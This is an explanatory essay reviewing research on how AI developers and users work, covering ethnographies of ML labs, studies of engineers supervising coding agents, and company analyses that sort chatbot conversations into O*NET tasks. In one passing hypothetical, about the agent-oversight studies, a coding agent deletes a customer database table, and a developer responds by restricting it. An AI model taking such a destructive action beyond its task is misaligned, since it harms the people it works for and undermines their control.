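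The strong version is hard to follow completely. Engineers have ways of making their work clear to each other, but they rarely have to explain it to someone who has never seen a training run. Anyone who writes that explanation has to decide what to spell out and what to skip, and can't make that decision using only the engineers' own methods.

### Recording people as they use AI

Researchers can also record the activity itself instead of relying on interviews. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, used video to study how people talk when a voice agent (an AI system that holds spoken conversations) is listening. Their 2022 recordings show museum visitors with Pepper, a robot that followed scripted rules. Their 2025 recordings show people at home with ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on a smartphone while they play cards or read the newspaper.

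The robot's software detects when someone is talking, and once the person has been silent for long enough, it treats their turn as finished and replies. OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly how ChatGPT's voice mode does this, but Rudaz and colleagues infer from its developer documentation and from users' complaints about interruptions that it works in much the same way.

Human listeners know that "uh huh" usually means "go on". An agent that relies on silence to detect the end of a turn may stop talking and answer it. It may also answer a remark that one card player makes to another. Rudaz and colleagues found that people shaped what they said around the constant risk of triggering a response, both with the robot and with ChatGPT. They call this the "omnirelevance" of human speech. Card players wouldn't use that word, but as with Schegloff's adjacency pairs, what matters is whether people act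 on the risk, which a researcher can look for on the video.

Other researchers have tested different turn-taking designs in experiments, one of which found that users thought a robot more cooperative when it also took account of where people were looking. An experiment like this can show which design people prefer, but not how they cope with a bad one from moment to moment. Interviews wouldn't be much better. A card player might complain that the phone kept interrupting, but few people could say exactly how they had changed the timing of a remark to their partner.

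The two sets of recordings are similar, even though the content of voice agents' replies became much better between 2022 and 2025. The timing of replies improved much less in the products that people used. Rudaz and colleagues ask whether the timing problem may even have got worse, since newer devices pick up more of what people say. Their findings could soon be out of date, because engineers have built systems that predict the end of a turn instead of waiting for silence, but in 2025 such systems were almost absent from commercial products.

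Recordings alone don't protect a researcher from constructive analysis, as Heritage and Raymond's work on apologies shows. *Orienting to the Phenomenon* even treats coding as something all interaction researchers do. Rudaz and colleagues also had to choose excerpts and name what the excerpts had in common. But if they work through an excerpt turn by turn, readers can see what each person was responding to, which a table of codes wouldn't show them.

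### Xavier's problem without codes

A researcher could study Xavier's trouble with Keras without assigning it a code, by looking at how his colleague answered his complaint. The colleague treated it as a problem to solve and asked about the version, though a complaint made aloud in a shared room might have got sympathy, a joke or no response.

"Keras" is an indexical expression here. It was specific enough for everyday talk between teammates but not for finding the error, and the colleague's question showed this without anyone having to explain it.

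The code "working from the name" leaves all of this out, but it connects Xavier's story with Frank's question about cluster sizes. An analyst using Crabtree's method would probably keep the two apart, because Xavier is talking about a software library and Frank about a measurement, and an ordinary listener wouldn't hear a common topic. Xavier's story would go with other developers' remarks about versions and borrowed code, perhaps under "problems with Keras". Xavier would recognise that label immediately, but nobody would learn anything about Frank from it.

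A recording would be the best evidence of how the colleague's question worked. Wolf and Paine had only Xavier's account, so nobody can check what he said to the room, how long he waited for an answer or whether someone else had already made a suggestion. He was also explaining to an interviewer why a simple problem had taken him days, and it was a good excuse that he and his teammate both used Keras. But a camera in the shared room might have recorded little of those days except Xavier typing. A researcher who had worked with Keras would probably have asked him why he didn't check the version on the first morning.

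## What have close studies of people who build AI found?

Saha does machine-learning work himself, so he could have asked Xavier that question. For his thesis, he did this work alongside the data scientists he was studying in Manchester and Liverpool. Most other researchers who study AI developers have watched or interviewed them and then used concepts from sociology to explain what they found.

### Learning data science in order to describe it

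Saha studies data science by doing tutorials, the step-by-step exercises from which programmers learn a technique. He counts this as fieldwork rather than preparation for it, because working data scientists do tutorials too. His own attempts are therefore examples of the activity he wants to describe, and he uses them to show how data scientists make their understanding visible to one another.

Suppose a tutorial's model should recognise 90% of the clothes in a set of photographs, but the learner's copy recognises only 71%. An observer would see her run the same code several times while she decides whether 71% is close enough and, if it isn't, whether to suspect a typing error, a different version of a library or the data. If she tells a colleague, "It runs, but it's low," he will understand that the code works and she wants help with something else. A researcher without the training would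 probably miss most of this, and few data scientists would remember it in an interview.

The technical terms in such a description are the data scientists' own. Saha takes his question from the literature, specifically from Lynch's phrase "praxiological foundations", which means the practical actions on which a technical result depends. He is not looking for a more general name for what the data scientists do.

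An earlier paper, *Thinking Like a Machine* (Saha, Brooker and colleagues, 2023), takes the same approach to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers by re-enacting its methods. Turing imagined a machine that writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions. His first example uses a four-line table to print 0 and 1 alternately. Anyone who follows the table by hand will see the pattern almost at once, and then has to ignore it and keep following the table one line at a time. Saha and colleagues argue that AI depends on practical work of this kind, which can't be seen in the finished technology. They find that work more interesting than the question of whether machines can think.

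The re-enactment is persuasive because readers can repeat it with a pencil. They can't so easily check what Saha learned in Manchester and Liverpool. Tutorials also differ from the rest of the job because whoever writes one knows how it should end, while nobody knows in advance what a client's data will show. Being a learner probably helped Saha notice steps that experienced data scientists take without thinking, but he may also have struggled over things they would never stop to consider.

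### What Engdahl found in computer vision laboratories

Engdahl spent four years among computer vision researchers. He conducted 36 interviews, spent a month at a leading academic laboratory in North America, and followed the construction of a benchmark dataset for 14 months. He also studied three laboratories that were adapting models to detect birds, detect cars and help with radiation therapy.

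Engdahl took some programming courses but was more of an outsider than Saha. He would sit beside a researcher, who either worked in silence and summed up occasionally or described the work while doing it. When a phrase confused Engdahl, he wrote it down and looked into it if it came up again elsewhere. He drew on Charmaz's version of grounded theory, but reread longer passages rather than coding line by line. He also wrote memos and went back and forth between his notes and existing sociological concepts.

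One group at the North American laboratory was building a system to predict how people will move when they dance. The researchers started with online videos of couples dancing. They estimated three-dimensional bodies from the flat images, a step they called "lifting", and reduced the dancers' movements to a limited vocabulary of numbered motions. A transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use to predict the next word, then predicted the next number. Because the three-dimensional bodies were estimates, one researcher called the data "pseudo ground truth".

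Engdahl calls this *pipeline welding*, or joining ready-made components so that each can use what the previous one produces. "Pipeline" is an ordinary word in the trade, and he added "welding", which draws attention to how badly the parts can fit. In another project, the researchers wanted users to type "find the red chair" and see the chair light up in a three-dimensional scene. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but its description of a coffee cup changed when the view widened to include the table. They solved the problem with an older technique that processes an image at several levels of detail, a solution one of them called "brute force".

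Once a system runs, the researchers have to work out what it is doing, because they can't read this from the millions of numbers inside it. They watch graphs during training, remove components to see what changes, and bring strange images to meetings. One researcher told Engdahl that experiments explained "the behavior of the black box, but not necessarily why it works". At one meeting, a group watched a computer-generated body move in an odd S shape. Someone asked whether the shape was in the training data or whether the model had learned to generate it. The presenter said he had written it himself and hadn't checked the training data.

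Engdahl uses this exchange to illustrate *awareness contexts*, a concept he borrowed from Glaser and Strauss's study of dying hospital patients. There, it described what people knew and whether they concealed it from one another. Engdahl extends it to include computer screens, program code and the assumption that data have a structure to be learned. This covers nearly any attempt to understand a model, so the concept no longer distinguishes between situations as it did in the original study.

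The original meaning fits the S-shaped movement well, because the presenter knew where it came from and the others didn't until somebody asked. It would also fit a situation Engdahl suggests for future research, in which a laboratory keeps quiet about a successful training run until it publishes the results.

An ethnomethodologist would be more interested in the question and answer. The questioner offered two explanations and the presenter rejected both, so everyone learned they had been looking for the cause in the wrong place. This describes how the group cleared up a mistake, but it gives a reader little to look for in another laboratory. With the concept, a reader can ask anywhere who knows how an output came about.

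The best-supported categories in Engdahl's study are two of the researchers' own words, "trick" and "hack". A group reconstructing a moving body from several cameras discussed whether to use a new tool for estimating depth. One member called it a hack, and the group decided to stay with methods it trusted and leave the tool for later. Engdahl also heard both words at other laboratories. When he asked about them, people smiled or laughed, and one explained that you say "hack" to talk an idea down and "trick" to be neutral. Tricks include practices that researchers rarely report in papers, such as saving copies of a model during training in case it later becomes unstable.

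The words are harder to define than this explanation suggests. The depth tool counted as a hack because it was new and nobody had tested it properly, but in another discussion a method risked the same label because it was old and obvious. "Hack" is an indexical expression, like "the model is broken", because its meaning depends on the context. Engdahl mostly summarises the meeting about the depth tool, so readers can't see how the others responded to the word, which would be the best evidence of what it meant there.

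Other researchers have to decide which activity to study. Żulicki (2024), in *Are They Doing Artificial Intelligence?*, drew on a three-year ethnography of data science in Poland. He used the sociologist Adele Clarke's framework, in which the analyst identifies a "primary activity" that holds a social world together. He explains how he constructed that category, which researchers who use the framework seldom do.

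Francis Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, goes further and tells fieldworkers in advance what to look for. He lists four moments at which a technical task involves a political choice:

- choosing which features of the world to use for prediction
- turning people and things into lists of numbers
- grouping those numbers into clusters
- dealing with data that change over time

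Grounded theorists would worry that this list forces categories onto the data. But engineers talk about feature extraction, vectors, clusters and drift, so the list is less foreign to them than "awareness contexts" would be. The claim that these are political choices comes from the researcher, and a fieldworker would still have to show what somebody gained or lost by them.

### Fairness and responsibility

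Many critics accuse computer scientists of reducing fairness to a mathematical problem and ignoring the society in which people use their systems. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) asked why this narrow approach persists even though funders, regulators and others increasingly want a broader one. They interviewed ten senior computer scientists at universities and research centres across Europe. Most had taken part in the same EU-funded project on fair AI, in which Fahimi and colleagues had noticed how much computer science dominated the results.

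The interviewees engaged with social questions to some extent, but they were unsure what socially oriented research would involve. They also had to write proposals, find money and staff, obtain data and models, and publish papers that their field would accept. Fahimi and colleagues conclude that the gap is partly organisational, not only a matter of what computer scientists believe.

To explain this, Fahimi and colleagues use three concepts from earlier studies of science. Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer researchers, called a problem *doable* when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider social world fit together. *Articulation work*, Strauss's term, is the planning and coordinating that makes them fit, and *tinkering* is coping with whatever goes wrong. Fahimi and colleagues illustrate the concepts with an imaginary doctoral student who wants to test whether people understand an AI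 system's explanations. If her supervisor has no time for meetings, she might tinker by offering to send video updates instead.

This account is fairer than one that blames computer scientists for not caring. But "doable" can become circular, because a researcher can always say afterwards that an abandoned project lacked the necessary fit. Predicting which projects will fail would be more informative. The interviews also can't show how much time a computer scientist would spend on social questions if the money and data were available.

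For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) chose to study AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where almost everyone already has a social purpose. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, study or oversee these systems, including software developers, police officers, researchers, and people from businesses and civil society. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

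The field is a good choice because commercial indifference can't easily explain disagreements among people who all want to stop trafficking. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a sign of trafficking. Developers have built systems that look for suspicious features in escort advertisements, but earlier research found the same features in advertisements for consensual sex work. Supposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. An investigator may value such a sign because it leads to evidence, while somebody who supports survivors may worry that it will put sex workers under surveillance. Deciding what the data mean therefore also involves deciding whom to expose to the police.

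Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow concerns like these through four moments: noticing a problem, judging how much it matters, trying to act on it, and getting it built into the system or failing to. They found that people often had genuine ethical commitments, but that their profession and organisation affected which problems they noticed and what they could do about them. Some concerns changed the system, while others were narrowed, were postponed or had no effect.

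Most of the concepts come from the literature. "Institutional logics" are the assumptions and practices that make some actions seem natural in an organisation, and a "moral economy" is a community's shared sense of what good work requires. Do-Ngoc and Carmel had identified several logics in an earlier analysis of the field, including one that treats trafficking as a crime to prosecute and another that treats it as a harm from which people need protection. They chose the interviewees partly to cover this variety, so finding it again is unsurprising. The importance of people's professional histories is more of a discovery, since it emerged during the analysis.

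The four moments are close to how anyone would describe acting on a worry, so they are unlikely to be wrong. They are still useful for finding out at which moment a concern was lost. A developer who never notices that an indicator also picks out sex workers needs different help from one who noticed and lost the argument. Six of the interviewees came through the researchers' professional connections and five through other interviewees. People with strong ethical commitments may also have been more willing to talk, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such commitments are.

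### An insider's account of a workaround

In a university project to let staff ask Microsoft Copilot about a development fund, the researcher needed no permission to watch because he was doing the work himself. Lee and colleagues call their method analytic autoethnography, which means using one's own experience to develop a theory. The data are the researcher's field notes, supplemented by emails and other records.

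They organise the story with Steven Alter's theory of workarounds, in which people whose goals conflict with what a system can do see a need for a workaround, think of possible ones, choose one and build it. The most vivid part of the story is when the author stops thinking "The AI cannot do this" and starts asking "What if I pre-process the data for the AI?" The theory provides a name for each step, but the story would be just as clear without it.

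The more valuable finding is that the workaround left non-technical staff dependent on a script the author had written, when the project was supposed to let them look things up without technical help. Because he had developed the script privately, it was also "shadow IT", a system outside the organisation's official control. A survey might record this as a successful use of Copilot and miss both problems.

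The categories for the other people are less convincing. On an earlier project, a manager suggested connecting the author's system to a centrally managed one. The author took this as an attempt to trap the work in bureaucracy, and he describes it in the paper as part of a pattern of "organisational territoriality". He acknowledges that this was his perception, but a manager who wanted to prevent shadow IT might have made the same suggestion. The category combines what the manager did with a guess about why, as "resisting unpaid work" did for Ravi, the data labeller.

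Lee and colleagues also use the term "articulation work", in their case for reshaping the data and dealing with office politics. Engdahl uses it for fitting software components together, and Fahimi and colleagues use it for making research possible. All three studies took the term from Strauss and the researchers who followed him, so their agreement partly reflects what they had read. The incidents they describe are better evidence of a common finding than the shared term is, because in each study people spend a lot of effort making separate things work together.

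### Engineers who supervise coding agents

Since 2025, researchers have observed developers who give much of their programming to AI agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines a survey with observations of 13 developers who had three to 25 years of experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people accept what an AI system writes without checking it closely. The developers brought their own tasks, eight for their jobs and five for side projects or open-source work. Five developers said their task was outside their professional field, which matters because an agent is harder to control when you can't easily tell whether it is right.

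*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who began overseeing an agent when they configured it and planned the task, and who kept checking as it worked. They also made up rules of thumb for dealing with uncertainty and changed their practices as they went. A company that records only whether someone approved the final code would therefore miss much of the oversight.

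Researchers differ in how much structure they bring to this work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides the supervision of automated systems into stages and loops, and examines how these apply to coding agents. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) starts from developers' free-text survey answers and examines what "collaboration" means when one partner is an agent. Developers may well use that word themselves, but they could mean anything from discussing a design to accepting a suggested change.

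With Sheridan's theory, researchers can compare programmers with, say, people who supervise industrial machinery, but they risk finding the theory's stages because they are looking for them. The study's recruitment may add to this risk. Each developer had to bring a shareable task with a clearly defined goal for a 40-minute session. These requirements make sense for an observation, but they exclude confidential code, jobs that run overnight, and tasks where the developer doesn't yet know what she wants, which may be the cases where supervising an agent is hardest.

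Companies that sell agents can study how people use them on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work from Claude per instruction.

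The 400,000 sessions are much better evidence of how developers usually divide the work than 13 observations, and no ethnographer could watch that many. But planning and execution are the company's categories, and some of what developers do is hard to place in either. For example, a developer might tell the agent never to touch the customer database because the agent once deleted a table. This instruction limits how the agent may work, but it is also a decision about what risks to accept, and the reason for it may come from an earlier session or a conversation at lunch.

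### Inside the leading companies

Most of what outsiders know about daily work at the leading AI companies comes from the companies themselves. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, conducted 53 detailed interviews and examined internal data on their use of Claude Code. The engineers reported higher productivity but worried about losing their skills and their jobs. One said, "I'm coming to work to put myself out of a job."

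The company deserves credit for publishing this, since the worries are not good advertising. The survey has the usual problems. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* starts by asking for the person's name, which may make employees careful about what they tell their employer. They then had to estimate what percentage of their work had involved AI 12 months earlier, choosing from bands such as 20–40% and 40–60%. Few people could remember this accurately, and "involved" might mean that Claude wrote a whole program or that somebody asked it one question. The interviews are a better way to find out what the engineers meant.

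*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) studied employees at Microsoft. The researchers first interviewed 22 people about what they valued in colleagues and in AI tools, then used the answers to design surveys that 1,534 people completed. The survey categories therefore had some basis in what employees had said. However, the study is about working with AI in an office, not about how Microsoft builds AI.

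Independent fieldwork inside these companies is scarce, so outsiders look for indirect evidence. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, read job advertisements, because the companies guard their strategies but have to recruit in public. For example, an advertisement for an engineer to work on camera software suggests that a company is planning a device with a camera. But it can't show what the engineer does after she is hired. Journalists get closer. Jasmine Sun, who has spent time with people building the most advanced AI in San Francisco, described her reporting to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 as an "anthropology of disruption". She reports a wide range of motives, including real optimism and the belief that the technology is coming whatever anyone does. It is easier to learn about people's motives by talking to them than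 to learn how they work, which a reporter would have to watch.

AI safety researchers are easier to observe because they argue so much online. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They thought these helped a fairly small group gain influence, but that its members might come to think too much alike.

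This is plausible, but forums show people presenting and defending their ideas. They don't show how a safety researcher decides that a model is deceiving her rather than making a mistake, or when she stops checking a surprising result. To learn that, somebody would have to sit with her while she works, as Engdahl did with computer vision researchers. The ethnographers' fear of "epistemic monoculture" also relies on their own category, and the people on the forums might describe the same agreement as the result of years of argument.

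Researchers can avoid the problem of access by studying a group they already belong to. For *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of AI researchers recorded 16 hours of discussion about their experiences over six months, then looked for themes in their notes. They write about alienation, a term with a long history in social theory, and about abstraction that has become disconnected from the world. They know the work well, but people who choose to spend 16 hours discussing their research communities are probably not typical members of those communities.

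Researchers can also join a team. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks as a member of a group developing a language-model system. The team's criteria for judging the model kept changing as the work went on, which is a good reason to observe it in person. In an interview after the project, people might well describe the final criteria as if they had used them all along.

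A leading AI company has little reason to let a researcher observe its work, since a visitor might see unreleased models, security weaknesses or plans useful to competitors. Researchers have had less trouble getting access to the low-paid platform workers on whom AI depends. For *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), seven training centres and other organisations in Bangladesh helped researchers study such workers for eight months. As a result, we may know more about the daily work of these workers than about that of the engineers who design the models.

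Even where researchers have access, AI use is hard to observe. *Configuration Work* (2025) points out that each user gets different outputs from a closed commercial service, and that people may not admit to using it. The researchers therefore invited people to a studio to follow a protocol that deliberately strained their usual way of working, so that AI's part in it would be easier to notice. This can bring out habits that people wouldn't mention in an interview. But the researchers created the situation they are observing, so they still need to find out whether people work the same way at their own desks.

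Engdahl partly solved this problem by studying the records that developers leave behind. He followed the dataset project through its website, discussion forum and public code repository, where people reported problems and explained their changes. To follow it fully, he had to sign a data licence and ask the main participants for their consent. This method works for academic and open-source projects, but the leading companies keep most such records private.

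The work is also changing faster than researchers can publish. Engdahl writes that he seemed to lose hold of his subject, so he followed particular projects instead of "AI" in general. His dissertation and Saha's both appeared in 2025. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic, its coding agent was making most of the decisions about how to carry out a task in a typical session. Anyone repeating Saha's study now would have to learn how data scientists instruct and check agents, as well as how they write code.

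Findings about how people judge a result should outlast findings about particular tools, because somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. But making that judgment may be getting harder. When Engdahl's group asked about the S-shaped movement, the presenter could say that he had written it himself. Today he might have to say that an agent had written it and that he would need to check.

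## What is lost when AI use is sorted into official lists of tasks?

When Anthropic analysed 400,000 coding sessions, it chose its own categories, planning and execution. In studies of AI use across the whole economy, AI companies usually take their categories from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of roughly 19,000 tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all used language models to sort conversations with their chatbots under O*NET entries. *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) compares studies of this kind, which covered between 200,000 and a million conversations each. The results are prominent in the public debate about AI and jobs, but the people who had the conversations did not help choose the categories.

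### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economics behind these studies is called the *task model*. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used it to explain why computers had affected occupations differently. They treated a job as a set of tasks, so a computer might take over some of a bookkeeper's tasks, speed up others and leave the rest unchanged. To apply the model to AI, researchers go through an occupation's tasks and decide which ones AI can do or is already doing. If there are many, they call the occupation highly exposed.

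O*NET has four levels. The most specific entries are tasks, such as "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". Above these are detailed work activities, then 332 intermediate activities, then a few very general ones. Different occupations can share an activity, which makes them easier to compare.

Many O*NET tasks combine several activities. If a laboratory technician asks a chatbot about chromosomes, it may be hard to tell whether she wants help choosing a method or identifying the pairs. Cai and colleagues therefore split the tasks into about 16,000 simpler activities and arranged them in hierarchies. This should make the matching more accurate, but the method still depends on the assumption that work comes in separate pieces.

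### Classifying one conversation

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), OpenAI's newest study of this kind, describes its procedure in enough detail to try it on an invented conversation. Nadia works in human resources at a company with 30 employees. She pastes a spreadsheet of overtime hours into ChatGPT and asks how much the company owes each person. The totals are too high because ChatGPT has counted lunch breaks, so she tells it that lunch is unpaid. One total still looks wrong, and she pastes in a clause from that employee's contract. Finally, she asks for an email explaining the payments to the staff.

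Chin and Richmond began with a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users who had stated their occupation. They classify single messages, though the model also sees up to nine earlier messages for context:

1. The model checks that the message is about work and that the user's country and occupation are known.
2. It picks the intermediate activity that fits best.
3. It picks a detailed activity, either from within that intermediate activity or from the five with the most similar titles.
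4. The researchers compare the detailed activity with those that O*NET associates with the user's occupation. They call the message "generic" if most of the occupation groups share the activity, "within occupation" if it belongs to the user's own, and "cross-occupation" if it belongs to another.

Nadia's messages would probably come out like this:

| Message | Activity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what the company owes each person | Calculating financial data | Cross-occupation |
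| Says that lunch is unpaid | Calculating financial data | Cross-occupation |
| Pastes in a clause from a contract | Calculating financial data | Cross-occupation |
| Asks for an email to the staff | Writing an email | Generic |

Each label is reasonable, but together they are misleading. Nadia did one calculation and corrected it twice, but the table lists three pieces of financial work. The table also leaves out everything she did without sending a message. For example, she may have deleted people's names from the spreadsheet before pasting it, and checked the totals against last month's payslips afterwards.

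The cross-occupation label is also easy to misread. Chin and Richmond found that 16.8% of messages concerned another occupation's tasks, or 43.5% once they left out the generic ones, and they suggest that AI may be broadening people's roles. But the label is based on O*NET's description of human resources, not on what Nadia did last year. In a company with no accountant, she may have been calculating overtime by hand for a decade. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell how people would have divided their work without AI, so their figures are better evidence that O*NET describes jobs too narrowly than that AI has broadened them.

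The largest category, "generic", contains 61.5% of the messages. It includes both a lawyer's email to a client and Nadia's email to the staff, although a careless sentence would have very different consequences in each.

Microsoft's researchers avoid some of these problems by giving each conversation one set of labels for what the user was trying to do and another for what the AI did. If Nadia had asked how to write a spreadsheet formula for overtime, her goal would still have been to calculate pay, but the AI would have been teaching. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot this way, and in 40% of them the two sets had no labels in common. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a newer Microsoft study of its office assistant, found an average of 1.68 activities per conversation in the users' goals and 3.26 in the assistant's actions.

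Anthropic matches each conversation to a task and then to the occupation that typically performs it, so Nadia's conversation might count as a payroll clerk's. The newest edition of its Economic Index, published in June 2026, is the first to link usage data to a user survey, which had about 9,700 respondents (Anthropic, 2026). Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for other things. The occupational figures therefore show whose traditional work Claude is doing, not who is using it.

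The June edition also sorts conversations by what they produce, such as a document, an explanation or an email. These labels are closer to how Nadia would describe what she got from ChatGPT. They don't depend on O*NET, which shows that the companies could put the same conversations into other categories if they had a reason to.

### What a common list makes possible

Governments collect figures on wages and employment by occupation. Because O*NET is also organised by occupation, researchers can combine those figures with data on AI use. Anthropic's "observed exposure" measure is based on which of the tasks that AI could speed up are already being automated at work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. If jobs for young people started to disappear mainly in exposed occupations, economists could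 notice in time to respond. Interviews with Nadia and her colleagues would do little to reveal such a trend.

A shared list also shows how AI use is spread across types of work. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that people had used Claude for more than 3,000 of O*NET's tasks, but that the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Repeating the count shows whether use is spreading to new tasks or becoming more concentrated.

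Chin and Richmond found that, among people who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9% of messages were cross-occupation in the smallest workspaces (two to five accounts), compared with 16.3% in those with more than 100 accounts. A plausible reason is that people in small firms have no specialist to ask. The pattern doesn't hold for the heaviest users, and a workspace can be smaller than the company that pays for it. Even so, a difference this small could not be detected without a very large sample.

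It is easy to read too much into these measures. Many people took Microsoft's study as a list of jobs that AI would eliminate, so the company published a clarification, *Applicability vs. job displacement*. AI can be useful for an occupation's tasks without replacing the people who do them.

The companies can over-interpret their own figures too. Respondents to Anthropic's survey said that AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure of their occupation suggests. Anthropic concludes that they "use AI for more than we give it credit for". But the survey asked what AI could do, while observed exposure measures what people have it do. A more convincing explanation, which Anthropic also gives, is that few people do every task on their occupation's list. The task model describes an average job, so it can understate how much AI could do for somebody who spends most of the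 week on the two tasks it does best.

### Eight students in Paris

*Configuration Work* starts from people instead of tasks. Gabriel Alcaras and Donato Ricci, of the French university Sciences Po, followed eight final-year master's students there from September 2024 to March 2025. The students were also working as interns, consultants or research assistants in fields including law, economics and urban planning. The researchers paid them and gave them professional accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral.

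The students met regularly to discuss exercises, such as annotating their past conversations or trying one prompt on several models. This produced 30 hours of recorded meetings, 400 pages of notes, more than 600 conversations and 8 hours of interviews. The researchers built their analysis from this material, drawing on Glaser and Strauss's 1967 version of grounded theory, and asked the students to comment on their drafts.

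Alcaras and Ricci's main concept is *configuration work*, the effort it takes to make a general-purpose system usable for a particular job. They modelled it on Strauss's "articulation work" and describe four consequences for the people who do it.

*Discretization* means dividing work into units that the system can handle. Alice, a legal intern, thought of analysing a legal question as one task. When she gave ChatGPT the whole question, it handled everything at once and gave a confused answer, so she learned to take it step by step. Constance, an economist, found that long prompts made the answers worse and began using a separate chat for each question. Another student compared the experience to fitting your job through a small window.

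Managers and engineers have divided up other people's work for centuries, but here the workers have to divide up their own, often only after the system has failed. Some work was hard to divide. Camille, who worked in corporate criminal law, needed a line of reasoning that developed over a long project, but ChatGPT did not build well on earlier versions.

This is a problem for the task model. Most of the students preferred to give the chatbot work that already came in units, such as translating, paraphrasing or formatting references. If others do the same, companies that study conversations will mostly see work that is easy to divide, and may conclude that work in general is like that. Each of Alice's questions would match an O*NET activity quite well, but partly because she had divided the work beforehand.

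*Cluttering* is the accumulation of small extra jobs, such as writing prompts, checking answers and deciding when to give up. Agnès, who had worked at an embassy, expected to learn how to control the output, but she felt the results became more random as she phrased her requests more precisely. Tobias, a public policy student, settled for adding "this is very important for my work" to his prompts. He couldn't tell whether it helped, but it let him feel he had made enough effort. The researchers had expected at least some students to enjoy trying to get better answers, but none did.

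The third consequence is *attunement*, or gradually adjusting to what the system is like. At first, many of the students treated it as a fellow expert. Later, Camille compared it to a client who needed everything explained, and then to an intern who never learned. The students also found uses they hadn't planned. Charlotte got nervous before phone calls, especially in English, so she asked ChatGPT for a short script, though she rarely looked at it. Having the script made her feel prepared, and she was less embarrassed than if she had spent the time writing it herself.

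An O*NET label for this conversation might be accurate, since ChatGPT did write a script for a call, but it would misrepresent what Charlotte wanted. Chin and Richmond list as a limitation of their study that they can't see whether anybody used an answer. An unused answer would normally suggest a failure, but Charlotte's script did what she needed even though she ignored it.

*Desaturation* is the loss of variety and satisfaction in work. Guillaume, an urban planning intern, said that some of his routine tasks became boring only after he started giving them to the chatbot. Constance used it for all her programming and was pleased with the results, but she felt like "an interface for code that's already been written". Each success had "felt like a real event" when she was learning to program without it.

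### How far to trust the eight students

The evidence for the four consequences is uneven. It is strongest for discretization, because Constance used separate chats and the researchers could check the conversations. Desaturation is a claim about what caused a feeling, and the feeling could have other causes. Routine tasks usually get duller after six months, with or without a chatbot, and beginners are often thrilled when their first programs run. The study had no comparison group of interns who worked without AI, so it can't separate these explanations. Guillaume's view that the way he used the system created the boredom deserves some weight, but he couldn't make that comparison either.

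The participants were also unusual in that they attended an elite university, were near the start of their careers, and volunteered to reflect on their chatbot use for months. The researchers say that later groups, including mid-career artists, support the findings, but the published analysis covers only the first eight people. The researchers also don't expect every worker to experience all four consequences.

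The regular exercises may have changed how the students used AI. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot during six months of 2024 and found that individuals' habits barely changed, with their messages becoming only 6–10% more complex. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Camille could stop treating ChatGPT as a colleague without writing longer messages, so these findings are consistent with the Paris study. But most people don't have researchers asking them every few weeks what they have learned, so they may adjust less than she did.

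"Configuration work" is an outside category too. The students spoke of a small window and of "silly work" (Charlotte's name for tasks like the phone script), while "discretization" and "desaturation" are the researchers' words. But the students clearly did divide up questions and check answers, whatever they called it. "Cluttering" adds a judgement, because it implies that the effort is an obstacle. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford group used the company's tools to analyse Claude conversations and found that friction was common but often productive, since it made people clarify what they wanted. Alice's trouble with her legal question could be either an obstacle or productive friction.

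The Stanford result has its own weakness, because Claude sorted the conversations by answering the researchers' questions about them. Anthropic admits that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, which are hard to detect because nobody may read the original conversations. The Paris researchers could read the students' conversations and ask them what they had meant.

Some of the effort may have been specific to the chatbots of 2024 and 2025. According to Anthropic's June report, when people produce a blog post or article in its ordinary chat or Cowork agent, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session has a single human prompt, although some of those prompts may depend on instructions the user wrote earlier.

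But agents can create more to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour the company's employees worked. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them.

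This makes it less likely that the students struggled only because they were beginners, since Anthropic's employees presumably know how to use Claude. It also provides a measure of what people get for the effort, which the Paris study lacks. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so configuration work can be real and tiring and still be worth doing.

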